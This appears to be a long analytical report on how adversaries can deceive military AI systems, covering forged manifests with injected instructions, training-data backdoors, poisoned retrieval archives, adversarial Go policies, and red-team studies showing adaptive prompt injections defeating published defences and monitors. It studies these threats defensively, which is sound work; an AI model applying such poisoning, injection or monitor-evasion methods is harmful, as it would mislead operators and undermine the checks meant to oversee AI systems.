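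A perfect copy is an extreme case. Real forgers make mistakes that a filter can use to detect them, such as reusing container numbers, misspelling the names of ports or declaring pumps that weigh too little. Injected instructions also tend to stand out. Genuine manifests contain instructions for handling cargo, such as keeping a crate dry or upright, but few about how a computer should summarise the page.

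Ordinary data security does little against a good forgery. When the navy receives a document, it can compute a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. A forged manifest is already false when it arrives, so the fingerprint can show only whether the forgery has been changed since. Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who worked in intelligence and cyber operations, said in a talk reported in SC Media's *The Flip*: "Integrity means not altered. It has never meant true." Similarly, a signature can prove who issued the manifest but not what is in the crates.

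Integrity checks are more useful against an intruder who changes existing records. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports on warnings from Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command. As summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити*, Bradley sees protecting intelligence databases from hostile AI agents that could alter information unnoticed from inside as a key challenge. A fingerprint taken beforehand would expose such a change unless the intruder could also replace the fingerprint.

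A forged manifest can also fool a human clerk, but the clerk sees the stamp and signature and may telephone the port. The officer who reads the model's summary sees only "pump parts, twelve crates", which looks the same as a hundred true entries. Because the same model reads every manifest, a forgery that works once will probably work again.

To discover the lie, the navy needs information that the smuggler did not write, such as an X-ray of the container or the export records of the port where the ship loaded. It can also search for the company that owns the cargo, but this helps only if the smuggler has not already planted the results.

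### Poisoned training data

In the best-known recent measurement of data poisoning, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many corrupted documents an attacker must get into a language model's training data to create a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off. According to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, about 250 were enough. The researchers also found that the success rate depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. It stayed constant across model sizes, although the larger models learned from far more clean data.

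This makes dilution a poor defence. A set of 250 planted documents makes up 0.0025 per cent of a collection of 10 million, but only 0.000025 per cent of a collection of a billion. If the finding extends to collections of that size, the hundredfold increase gives the developer no added protection.

According to ExecutiveGov, the backdoor in the experiment only made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. An analyst would notice this at once. An enemy would prefer a model that writes normally but misidentifies one kind of cargo, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents can produce one. ExecutiveGov also writes that the method works on a model "of any size", but tests on a limited range of models cannot support that claim.

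Attackers can also exploit the labels in training data. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, a commentary from the US Military Academy at West Point, lists label flipping and clean-label attacks among the methods that could compromise US military systems. In label flipping, the attacker changes the answers attached to training examples, for instance from "weapons" to "no weapons", which requires access to the records. In a clean-label attack, the answers are correct. For example, a hostile state could send empty ships along odd routes. The navy would board some and correctly record "no weapons", so an auditor who checked every record would find no error.

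### Poisoned archives and planted web pages

Many systems look up information while they are running. Software compares the user's question with stored passages, ranks the passages by how closely they match, and gives the model the top few along with the question. An attacker only needs to outrank the genuine passages for one question, which doesn't require corrupting much of the archive.

Suppose the watch system searches 2 million passages and gives the model the five that rank highest. An officer asks about the company that owns the twelve crates. The company is new, so only three genuine passages mention it. The smuggler has planted eight more that describe it as a respected pump dealer, in words close to those an officer would use. If five of his passages rank highest, he has written everything the model reads about the company, although his passages make up only 0.0004 per cent of the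 archive. If the company were a famous shipping line, his passages would have to outrank thousands of genuine ones.

Once someone notices the poisoning, a poisoned passage is easier to remove than the effects of poisoned training data. A military can delete the passage so that later searches no longer find it, but what a model learned in training stays in its parameters until someone retrains or replaces the model.

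Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence of planted content reaching AI systems comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. These citations don't establish that the chatbots repeated false claims, since a chatbot may cite a page to correct it, and ExecutiveGov doesn't report how often either happened. The trade publication OODA Loop interprets recent reporting as a Russian shift from persuading people towards contaminating what AI systems read, but it offers no measurements.

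O'Brien, who advises the analysis firm Cyabra, according to SC Media, said the firm identified 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content, with 145 million views, in the first week of the recent escalation with Iran. These figures cover what people could see online and don't measure how much of this material entered a military database or changed an answer that a language model drew from one.

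### The Chinese ship

An incident during the war with Iran shows how far one misreading can spread, although nobody has reported that an enemy caused the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

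*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and this format apparently made the answer look like conventional analysis.

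US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and halted the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

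CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. Many outlets have retold it, but they all rely on CNN, so none independently confirms it. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose account appeared in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to check one source's description of the report as "entirely false".

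The retellings also differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst combined the open and secret information. Schuler writes that the chatbot did, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the analyst feeding in the mixture. If the chatbot found the open material itself, anyone able to publish a web page had a chance to influence the answer, but if the analyst selected it, an enemy would first have had to deceive them.

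It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. According to the Hindustan Times, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, an enemy could rehearse a prompt injection on the commercial version. David C expects attackers to need several attempts and recommends watching for the failures, but failures on a separate copy would not appear in the military's logs.

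Officials caught the error by going back to the evidence. That works when a chatbot has misread a genuine document, because the document does not support the answer. If a hostile state had forged the manifest to get the United States to board the ship, the document would have supported the answer, and the same check would have made officials more confident. To catch the forgery, they would have needed a second source that the forger had not tampered with.

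CNN's sources describe conditions in which other errors could spread the same way. One source said AI tools had invented similar things elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no number. Some officials said that rapid adoption puts analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Different parts of the government use different tools and safety rules, and there is no single standard for verifying the output.

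### More sources, more exposure

Two American analysts, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco, argue in *The Data Is the Target* (November 2026) that AI decision-support systems are attractive targets because they are valuable. They expect armed forces to keep striking an opponent's bases, ships and tanks, but also to deliberately attack networks, data centres, undersea cables and the data that the systems learn from and analyse.

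Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have reason to combine their own sensor readings and secret intelligence with commercial and public information. Each addition makes the system more useful but also more exposed to deception, according to a passage reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire. Attackers can also use AI to produce false images and forged documents in large numbers.

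The Maven system already draws on a wide mix of sources, including satellites, data brokers, the military's own drones and sensors, and social media, according to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. An enemy can post on social media for free, but needs either a physical decoy or access to the network to produce a false satellite picture.

Open sources can be worth the risk. After an explosion near her base in Kabul in 2014, O'Brien used a Twitter feed to identify the vehicle and the intersection and to get early casualty estimates, before official channels had any information.

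A calculation helps show when extra sources do harm. Suppose an enemy has a 2 per cent chance of planting a convincing false item in any one source, independently of the others. With *k* sources, the chance that at least one contains such an item is 1 − 0.98^*k*.

| Number of sources | At least one contains a planted item | At least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |

If one alarming item is enough to launch a boarding party, the first column of percentages gives the risk. If the navy requires two sources, the risk is lower than the second column shows, because the two false items must also agree. Under either rule, the risk rises with the number of sources. However, the stricter rule would have delayed any response to the Twitter feed in Kabul until a second source confirmed it.

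The two-source rule's weak assumption is that the sources are independent. Websites copy one another, and a network such as Pravda can publish the same story on many of them. A system that counts websites would treat this as broad confirmation. To apply the rule properly, the navy has to know where each source got its information, but public web pages often don't show this.

Bresnick and Probasco use the Chinese ship as an example of the danger of combining data sources, but the case only partly supports their point. It is evidence that a system with access to mixed data can produce a dangerous answer. However, the sources did not establish that the mixing caused the error, and nobody has alleged that the data were corrupt. The article also says the ship was bound for Iran, whereas AFP notes that CNN did not specify a destination.

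They also warn that corrupted data may do harm beyond the attacker's target. An enemy may intend only to fool a targeting system, but insurers, ports and civilian crews use the same shipping or mapping data. The corruption could lead to economic losses, civilian harm and escalation. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, finds that proposals for governing military AI rarely address how disrupting these systems could threaten strategic stability.

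### Decoy phones with invented users

The Pentagon is looking for ways to deceive its opponents' software. Mobile phones constantly emit data such as their location and identity numbers, and an enemy with access to the phone network can use this data to map bases or notice preparations for a mission. According to the Military Times, the Pentagon has asked small businesses for a device that would hide real users among fake ones.

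Each decoy would generate phone signals for at least two AI "personas", and later four or more. It should weigh less than two pounds and run for up to 36 hours. The personas must "mimic realistic patterns of life to defeat automated network analysis". At first they need to defeat basic traffic analysis (who transmits, when and where), and eventually behavioural tracking by advanced AI. The project would move from a design to a prototype and then to finished devices, some the size of a Wi-Fi router and others small enough for one person to carry.

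This would be false content for the enemy's software in the same sense as the forged manifest. The phone network would hold unaltered records of real transmissions, with the correct time and place, but no one would be using the phone.

Decoy traffic is much older than AI. According to the Military Times, Japan used false radio signals in 1941 to persuade American analysts that its fleet was at home while it sailed towards Pearl Harbor. The Pentagon now wants a decoy that can withstand analysis by software able to compare thousands of phones over weeks. Its request is good evidence that it takes this deception seriously, but not that it has a working device.

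The Lieber Institute commentary discusses covert operations to make an adversary's AI less reliable and warns that the United States must expect the same in return. It is an argument about strategy and does not document any such operation.

The builders of decoy phones will also have a testing problem. They will not have access to the enemy's analysis software, so they will have to test against a substitute, and the results may not transfer. In the field, they may be unable to tell whether a decoy has failed, because an enemy who has identified the invented users has good reason to keep that secret.

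## Why does a long record of passed tests say little about inputs an enemy chooses?

Suppose the navy improves its watch system and tests it on 10,000 approaches by ships carrying weapons. Each trial presents one ship's radar echo, broadcast position, deck and papers. The system flags all 10,000. The navy wants to know how often the system might still let such a ship pass.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

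If the true failure rate is *p*, the system passes one trial with probability 1 − *p* and *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. For 10,000 trials the bound is 0.03 per cent. If the true failure rate had been higher, the navy would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

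Medical statisticians published this rule in 1983 for trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI and calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. Kaur, who works in a security company's research laboratory, objects to the view that safety tests are nearly worthless. A clean result is good evidence against common failures, and the calculation shows how common a failure must be for the tests to rule it out.

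The bound depends on four conditions:

- The trials are independent. If the navy filmed 100 boats 100 times each, it may have little more than 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 3 per cent.
- The testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.06 per cent.
- The system in service is the one they tested.
- Ships in service come from the same distribution as ships in the test, with the same mix of hulls, routes and papers in the same proportions.

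Careful testers can meet the first three conditions. An enemy can break the fourth by choosing which ship to send.

Even when all four hold, failures may remain. A system with a true failure rate of 0.01 per cent passes 10,000 trials without a failure 37 per cent of the time, because 0.9999^10,000 is about 0.37. The navy would then be correct to state that the rate is below 0.03 per cent, but the system would still fail on one input in 10,000.

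### Average-case and worst-case risk

For an input *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the system fails on it, allowing for weather and random faults. Let *D* be the distribution from which the testers draw their inputs, and let *A* again be the set of everything the enemy can present. Then

average-case risk = average of *f*(*x*) over *x* drawn from *D*,

worst-case risk = maximum of *f*(*x*) over *x* in *A*.

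The 3/*n* rule bounds the average-case risk. The worst-case risk equals 1 − *p*(war), where *p*(war) is the lowest probability of correct behaviour an enemy can cause.

Average-case and worst-case risk can differ greatly. If we ignore the weather and a model always gives the same output for the same input, *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. If the model fails on one input in 10,000, its average-case risk is 0.01 per cent. If the enemy can present an input on which it fails, its worst-case risk is 100 per cent. Reducing the failure rate to one input in a million cuts the average-case risk a hundredfold, but the worst-case risk stays at 100 per cent.

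### What an enemy can do with a copy

A rare failure is harmless to the navy as long as nobody knows where it is. Suppose, though, that a smuggler has an exact copy of the system, perhaps from a captured drone. He generates 50,000 random variants of a boat, covering the same range as the navy's tests, and runs them through the copy. If the true failure rate is 0.01 per cent, his chance of finding at least one failure is

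1 − 0.9999^50,000 = 99.3%.

On average the enemy finds five failures, and he needs only one. He runs five times as many trials as the navy, using a method that is no cleverer.

If the copy is only similar to the real system, some of the failures he finds won't transfer. If each has an even chance of transferring, the rate of useful failures is 0.005 per cent, and his chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.99995^50,000, or 91.8 per cent. He can't tell from the copy which failures will work, so he may lose a boat or two finding out.

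Once the smuggler has an input that works, he can use it again. At a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, the navy would expect to miss 0.006 boats in 20 crossings, but the smuggler gets all 20 through unless the navy notices. It may not notice for some time, because a boat that the system wrongly lets pass looks the same in the records as a harmless one.

These figures also rest on assumptions, and some of them favour the smuggler:

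- His variants are independent and fail at the same rate as the navy's test inputs. A skilled attacker would search more efficiently than this.
- He can see when the copy fails.
- Where the copy is imperfect, each failure transfers independently of the others, and he tries every one of them on the real system.
- He can build at sea what he simulated on a computer. If he can build only one failing variant in ten, his chance with an exact copy drops from 99.3 to 39 per cent, though he can restore it by running ten times as many variants.
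- The same input fails every time, and the navy doesn't change the system in the meantime.

### The navy moves first

A player who sees the other's choice before making his own has an advantage in many games. The navy chooses a version of its system, tests it and puts it into service. The smuggler chooses his boat afterwards. Suppose the navy has two versions, each with a different weakness:

| | Wooden boat | Speedboat |
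|---|---|---|
| Version A | Gets through | Caught |
| Version B | Caught | Gets through |

If the smuggler had to commit himself first, the navy would pick the version that catches his boat, and nothing would get through. Since the navy commits itself first, the smuggler picks the boat that its version misses. With *s* for the system and *f*(*s*, *x*) for the chance that it fails on boat *x*, the general rule is

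min over *s* of [max over *x* of *f*(*s*, *x*)] ≥ max over *x* of [min over *s* of *f*(*s*, *x*)].

The left side is the navy's risk when it moves first, and the right side is its risk when it moves second. In the table, these risks are 1 and 0.

A benign test leaves this second move out.

The navy could hide its choice by picking a version at random each morning. Either boat would then get through half the time, provided the smuggler can't find out which version is running. This is better than certain failure, but it requires two versions that fail on different boats. The navy can also respond to a new boat with a new version, but the old certificate doesn't cover the new version, and the smuggler can respond again.

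### Adding known attacks to the test

Retraining and testing a system on the enemy's known tricks may not make it harder for him to find new ones. Suppose the navy seizes ten boats that had fooled its system on earlier trips, retrains the system on them and adds them to the test. The system now flags all 10,010 boats in the test. Smugglers reuse what works, so the retraining will catch some of them. But the retrained system is a new one, and if it fails on 0.01 per cent of inputs, as the old one did, a smuggler who gets a copy and repeats his computer search has the same 99.3 per cent chance of success.

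The National Academies found that ordinary performance often falls as robustness to attacks improves, and that nobody understands this trade-off well, even on standard research data. They also warn that an enemy who only reads the training and test data can use it to help work out which manipulations will succeed.

If *A* were small, the navy could eventually test all of it. The boat with five variable features had 1,024 possible appearances, and one with ten such features would have 1,048,576. Quantities such as speed, angle and paint colour vary continuously, so the navy could never test every value.

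The navy can use test results to predict how a system will handle untested inputs only if it assumes something about how tested and untested inputs are related. For any finite set of tests that a system has passed, one can imagine a second system that gives the same output on every test but fails on some other input. The results fit both systems equally well, so the navy can't tell from them alone which one it has.

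The 3/*n* rule relies on one such assumption, that test inputs are sampled at random from a fixed distribution. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) examines the probability that the next input will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. If inputs are drawn independently from any one distribution, this probability never rises as testing continues and eventually approaches zero. But according to the paper, a limit on the probability set in advance, without assumptions about the distribution, would have to be 100 per cent, since the unseen failures could be spread over so many rare inputs that testing hardly reduces the probability of meeting one. The paper's method instead computes a limit from the test results as they come in, and testing can stop once the limit is low enough. An extension allows the inputs in service to differ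 from those in the test if testers know how the distribution has shifted, but the navy doesn't know what shift a smuggler is planning.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an estimate can be when the shift is unknown. The proof compares two systems that behave identically except on a rare set of inputs, where one is safe and the other isn't. Suppose these inputs turn up once in 100,000 test draws, but smugglers use them on every trip. After 10,000 tests, there is a 90 per cent chance that the testers have not seen one. If the two systems are equally likely, Srivastava's formula implies that even the best estimate of the wartime failure rate will be off by at least 22 percentage points on average. The navy would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one of these inputs.

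Testers could also assume smoothness, meaning that the system treats similar inputs similarly. If every failure at one hull length also occurred at all lengths within a metre, trials at two-metre intervals would find it. Covering every combination of five such measurements at ten settings each takes 100,000 trials, and covering ten measurements takes 10 billion. Trained models also violate smoothness. The National Academies point out that a little extra sensor noise, perhaps invisible to the human eye, can change how a model classifies an object. Mathematical robustness guarantees replace the assumption with a proof for a stated range of inputs, which a test record alone cannot provide.

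### Hidden triggers

The smuggler has to look for a failure that the developers left by accident, but a hostile state that has poisoned the training data to create a backdoor already knows which input will make the system fail.

The National Academies conclude that for such attacks it is "intractable to test against all possible triggers", and that attackers have techniques for hiding triggers from both people and machines. If the trigger were a two-colour pattern painted on a ship's deck, on a grid of eight squares by eight, there would be 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need about 585,000 years to check them all. That count covers only one size, one place on the ship and two colours, and the tester wouldn't know that the trigger was a deck pattern.

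Searching more cleverly than by brute force may help against a clumsy backdoor, but Srivastava proves that it cannot help against all backdoors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder with a secret key could make a system whose unsafe behaviour no tester can reliably detect from its outputs with any realistic amount of computing. The proof shows that such a system is possible, but gives no reason to think that anyone has put one into a weapon.

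The National Academies therefore recommend making backdoors hard to plant and adding monitors that check the system while it runs. Testers can simulate a backdoor to see whether the monitors react. But the Academies propose the monitors for attacks meant to degrade overall performance. The monitors could miss a trigger that lets one freighter through each month, because it would barely change any overall measure.

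### Superhuman Go programs

The argument so far is arithmetic, and it doesn't settle whether very capable systems have failures that an opponent can find with reasonable effort. The board game Go is a good test case. Two players place stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Computers have played Go far better than people for years, and developers train the programs by having them play opponents of equal strength.

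In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary program by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but had no access to the network's parameters. KataGo did not change during the attack.

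Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers gave KataGo a fixed rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

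When the researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, they got a second adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. A "visit" is roughly one position that KataGo examines before a move. At 4,096 visits per move, the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the adversary beat the unpatched program in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of a lost game, often until one move before the capture.

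KataGo beats professional Go players but loses to an adversary program trained to find one weakness in its play. The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. KataGo's average strength therefore did not predict how it would do against this opponent.

A long record of ordinary games had not exposed the problem on this scale. KataGo's website lists about 93 million training games and 2 million rating games in a run that began in 2020. The ratings may be slightly inflated, according to the site, because the networks play only other KataGo networks. KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, did know of the weakness. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalls that when people first noticed it in about 2020 or 2021, he checked two or three other leading programs and found the same misjudgement in all of them. Yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited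 it before they did. The shared flaw is also a problem for a navy that hopes to protect itself by switching between versions, since separately built systems may fail on the same inputs.

People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a researcher and Go expert, used it to beat a top KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer, according to *Human games*, a collection of the project's game records.

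### Attempts to defend the Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of training games from positions that contained the ring trick. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a variation on the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences. The first was KataGo's existing training on hand-written positions, which had by then continued for longer. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, retraining KataGo against each new adversary. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended system.

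| Defence | New adversary | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | Gift trick | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring trick | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 network | Ring trick | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Same network | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
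| Same network | Trained through all nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring trick | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift trick, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The other successful adversaries mostly used versions of the ring. Human players see little difference between these versions and can defend against all of them, but a network that had learned to handle one version often failed against another. Against the first defence, extra training raised the old adversary's win rate from zero to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computing as the defence had.

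The defences did work against some attacks. The 4 per cent figure, from *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of the same project, shows that one adversary became almost useless once the defended program searched further ahead. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They think a program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, though none of their own programs became fully robust.

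The newest network attacked in these experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo's website has announcements of strong new networks from March and April 2026, but no results against freshly trained adversaries. The new networks may be more robust, or only better at ordinary Go.

### Enemies with limited means

The Go researchers had advantages that a smuggler may lack. They had a working copy of their target, could play it as often as they liked and always knew who had won. Training the ring adversary took about 2,200 processor-days, 14 per cent of the computing time used to train KataGo. A state with 100 such processors could do that in about three weeks, but few smugglers could. When the adversary played two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against, it won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games.

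The worst case may therefore overstate the danger, because real enemies have limited money, time and access, and have to build their deceptions out of wood, metal and radio equipment. The National Academies doubted that attacks needing the whole model would be practical, also because access is limited. Secrecy alone is a weak limit, since RAND's image classifier did badly even against attackers who knew nothing about it. Even so, a certificate doesn't have to cover an enemy with unlimited powers.

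The navy can turn this into a bound between the average case and the worst case if it states what the enemy can do. The first way is to limit the number of attempts. If each of *m* attempts has a probability of at most *q* of finding a failure, the chance that at least one does is at most *mq*. Suppose smugglers have no copy of the system, so they have to experiment with real boats, and they can make 50 attempts before the navy changes the system. With the test's upper bound of 0.03 per cent for *q*, their chance of success is at most 50 × 0.03 per cent, or 1.5 per cent.

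The next table applies the same reasoning to other limits. The navy doesn't know the true failure rate, so it would have to use the right-hand column for its certificate.

| What the enemy can do | Chance of finding a usable failure if the true rate is 0.01% | The same if the true rate is 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 attempts on an exact copy | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 50,000 attempts on a similar copy, half of failures transfer | 91.8% | 99.9% |
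| 50,000 attempts on a poor copy, 1 in 20 failures transfers | 22% | 53% |
| 50 attempts with real boats, no copy | 0.5% | 1.5% |

All these figures assume that the enemy does no better than random guessing. Srivastava proves that the *mq* limit holds even for someone who chooses each attempt based on earlier results, but only if failures are scattered so irregularly that those results don't help find the next one. Real failures tend to cluster, as the many versions of the ring trick did. If a skilled smuggler's attempts are ten times as likely to succeed as random ones, the 1.5 per cent becomes 15 per cent. If they are 100 times as likely, it becomes 150 per cent, so the formula no longer sets a limit.

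The second way is to limit what the enemy can build. Suppose the navy is sure that smugglers can change only two of a boat's five features, each in four ways. That leaves 16 possible appearances. The navy can test each one 200 times in varied weather, for 3,200 trials in all. If the system never fails, the navy can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 2.8 per cent for every one of the 16. This bound covers the worst case, so it holds however carefully a smuggler chooses among them. If smugglers could change all five features, the navy would have to test 1,024 appearances, which would take 204,800 trials.

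To state either kind of bound, the navy has to know:

- whether the enemy has a copy, and how closely it matches the real system
- how many attempts he can make before the system changes
- what he learns from each attempt
- how much better than random his attempts are
- which signals, shapes and documents he can produce
- how often he can reuse a successful input before someone notices.

The navy can't learn most of this by testing its own system. It needs intelligence about the enemy, which may be wrong or go out of date. If a patrol drone carrying the model disappears, the navy has to move from the bottom row of the table to the top, and its bound rises from 1.5 per cent to over 99.9 per cent even though the software hasn't changed.

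## Why can a red team not stand in for the enemy?

The navy can have a red team attack the system instead of guessing what an enemy might try. A former smuggler on the team might notice that the 20 boats the system missed in the benign test were all low wooden ones with covered decks, and put another boat like them in the water within a week.

Red teams regularly find failures of this kind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tested how easily planted text could hijack an agent that handled email, files and calendars in a simulated office. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model and tested them on office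 tasks they had not used to develop them. The best new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they were not written for.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and these rates don't describe current models. The comparison is still useful because both tests used the same model. Testers who had tried only the known attacks would have reported a rate of 11 per cent.

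Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. CAISI picked five harmful tasks on which attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, and repeated each attack 25 times. Of these attacks, 80 per cent succeeded at least once. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once. The 80 per cent figure shows that the tasks differed greatly and that some attacks rarely worked even when repeated.

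When developers repair the flaws a red team finds, the next attacker has to work harder, but the navy can't learn from those repairs how much effort its enemy is willing to make.

### Twelve defences that passed their first tests

Most published defences for language models guard against prompt injection, and a few against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants forbidden output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the developers had reported attack success near zero, but they had usually tested with weak automated attacks or a fixed list of known attack texts that did not adapt to the defence.

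Some of the 12 defences put extra instructions or markers around untrusted text, and some retrain the model on known attacks. Others add a separate filter, or run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. For each defence, the researchers chose the adaptive attack they thought most likely to break it, from several kinds of computer search and a public contest with more than 500 participants. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent against most of the 12.

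Part of the study used a common benchmark of office and travel tasks, so readers can compare one standard fixed attack with an adaptive search of up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Defence | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks the text) | 0% | 47% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 0% | 69% | 21% | 95% |
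| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 49% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 89% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A tester who used only that attack would have concluded that the model needed no protection. The table also shows that the 90 per cent figure doesn't hold for every model. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini about as often as the others, but they did not run one. PIGuard gave both models some protection, but with the filter on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks instead of 74 per cent.

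People did better than the search program. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. However, this compares one run of the program with a crowd of up to several hundred. The best single contestant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent, and two others did worse than the program. The appendix lists a few combinations of model and defence with a contestant success rate of 0.0 per cent. Either those combinations are not among the 29, or the rate was rounded down from a few successes.

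### Comparisons from 2026

Later studies find the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though none is as broad. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack against each. The average rate rose from 22 per cent with fixed attacks to 42 per cent with adaptive ones. To save computing, they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, so the choice of cases may explain part of the rise. Their own defence kept the success rate of every adaptive attack they tried below 10 per cent, but they tested it themselves, as the builders of the earlier 12 defences had tested theirs.

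Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that click through websites in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They tested 21 combinations of agent and defence, all on one small model. In 16 of them, the fixed attack already succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time, so an adaptive attack had little room to do better. Adaptation made the clearest difference against a detector called SnapGuard, raising the success rate from 16 to 81 per cent on one type of agent and from 24 to 78 per cent on the other. The team then retrained a different detector on the attack pages they had made. It stopped all of those attacks, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1 per cent to 39 per cent on one type of agent and 77 per cent on the other. If a watch system had false alarm rates this high, the navy would board a large share of the harmless ships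 in the strait.

A defence that keeps learning may do better than one that stays fixed. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes itself a new rule after each successful attack. They tested it with two adaptive jailbreak programs. Against DeepSeek V4 Flash, one program succeeded 50 per cent of the time with no defence, 35 per cent with the best fixed defence and 8 per cent with the learning one. The other program's rates were 98, 80 and 18 per cent. On Kimi K3, which resisted better to begin with, the learning defence cut both programs' success rates to about 10 per cent.

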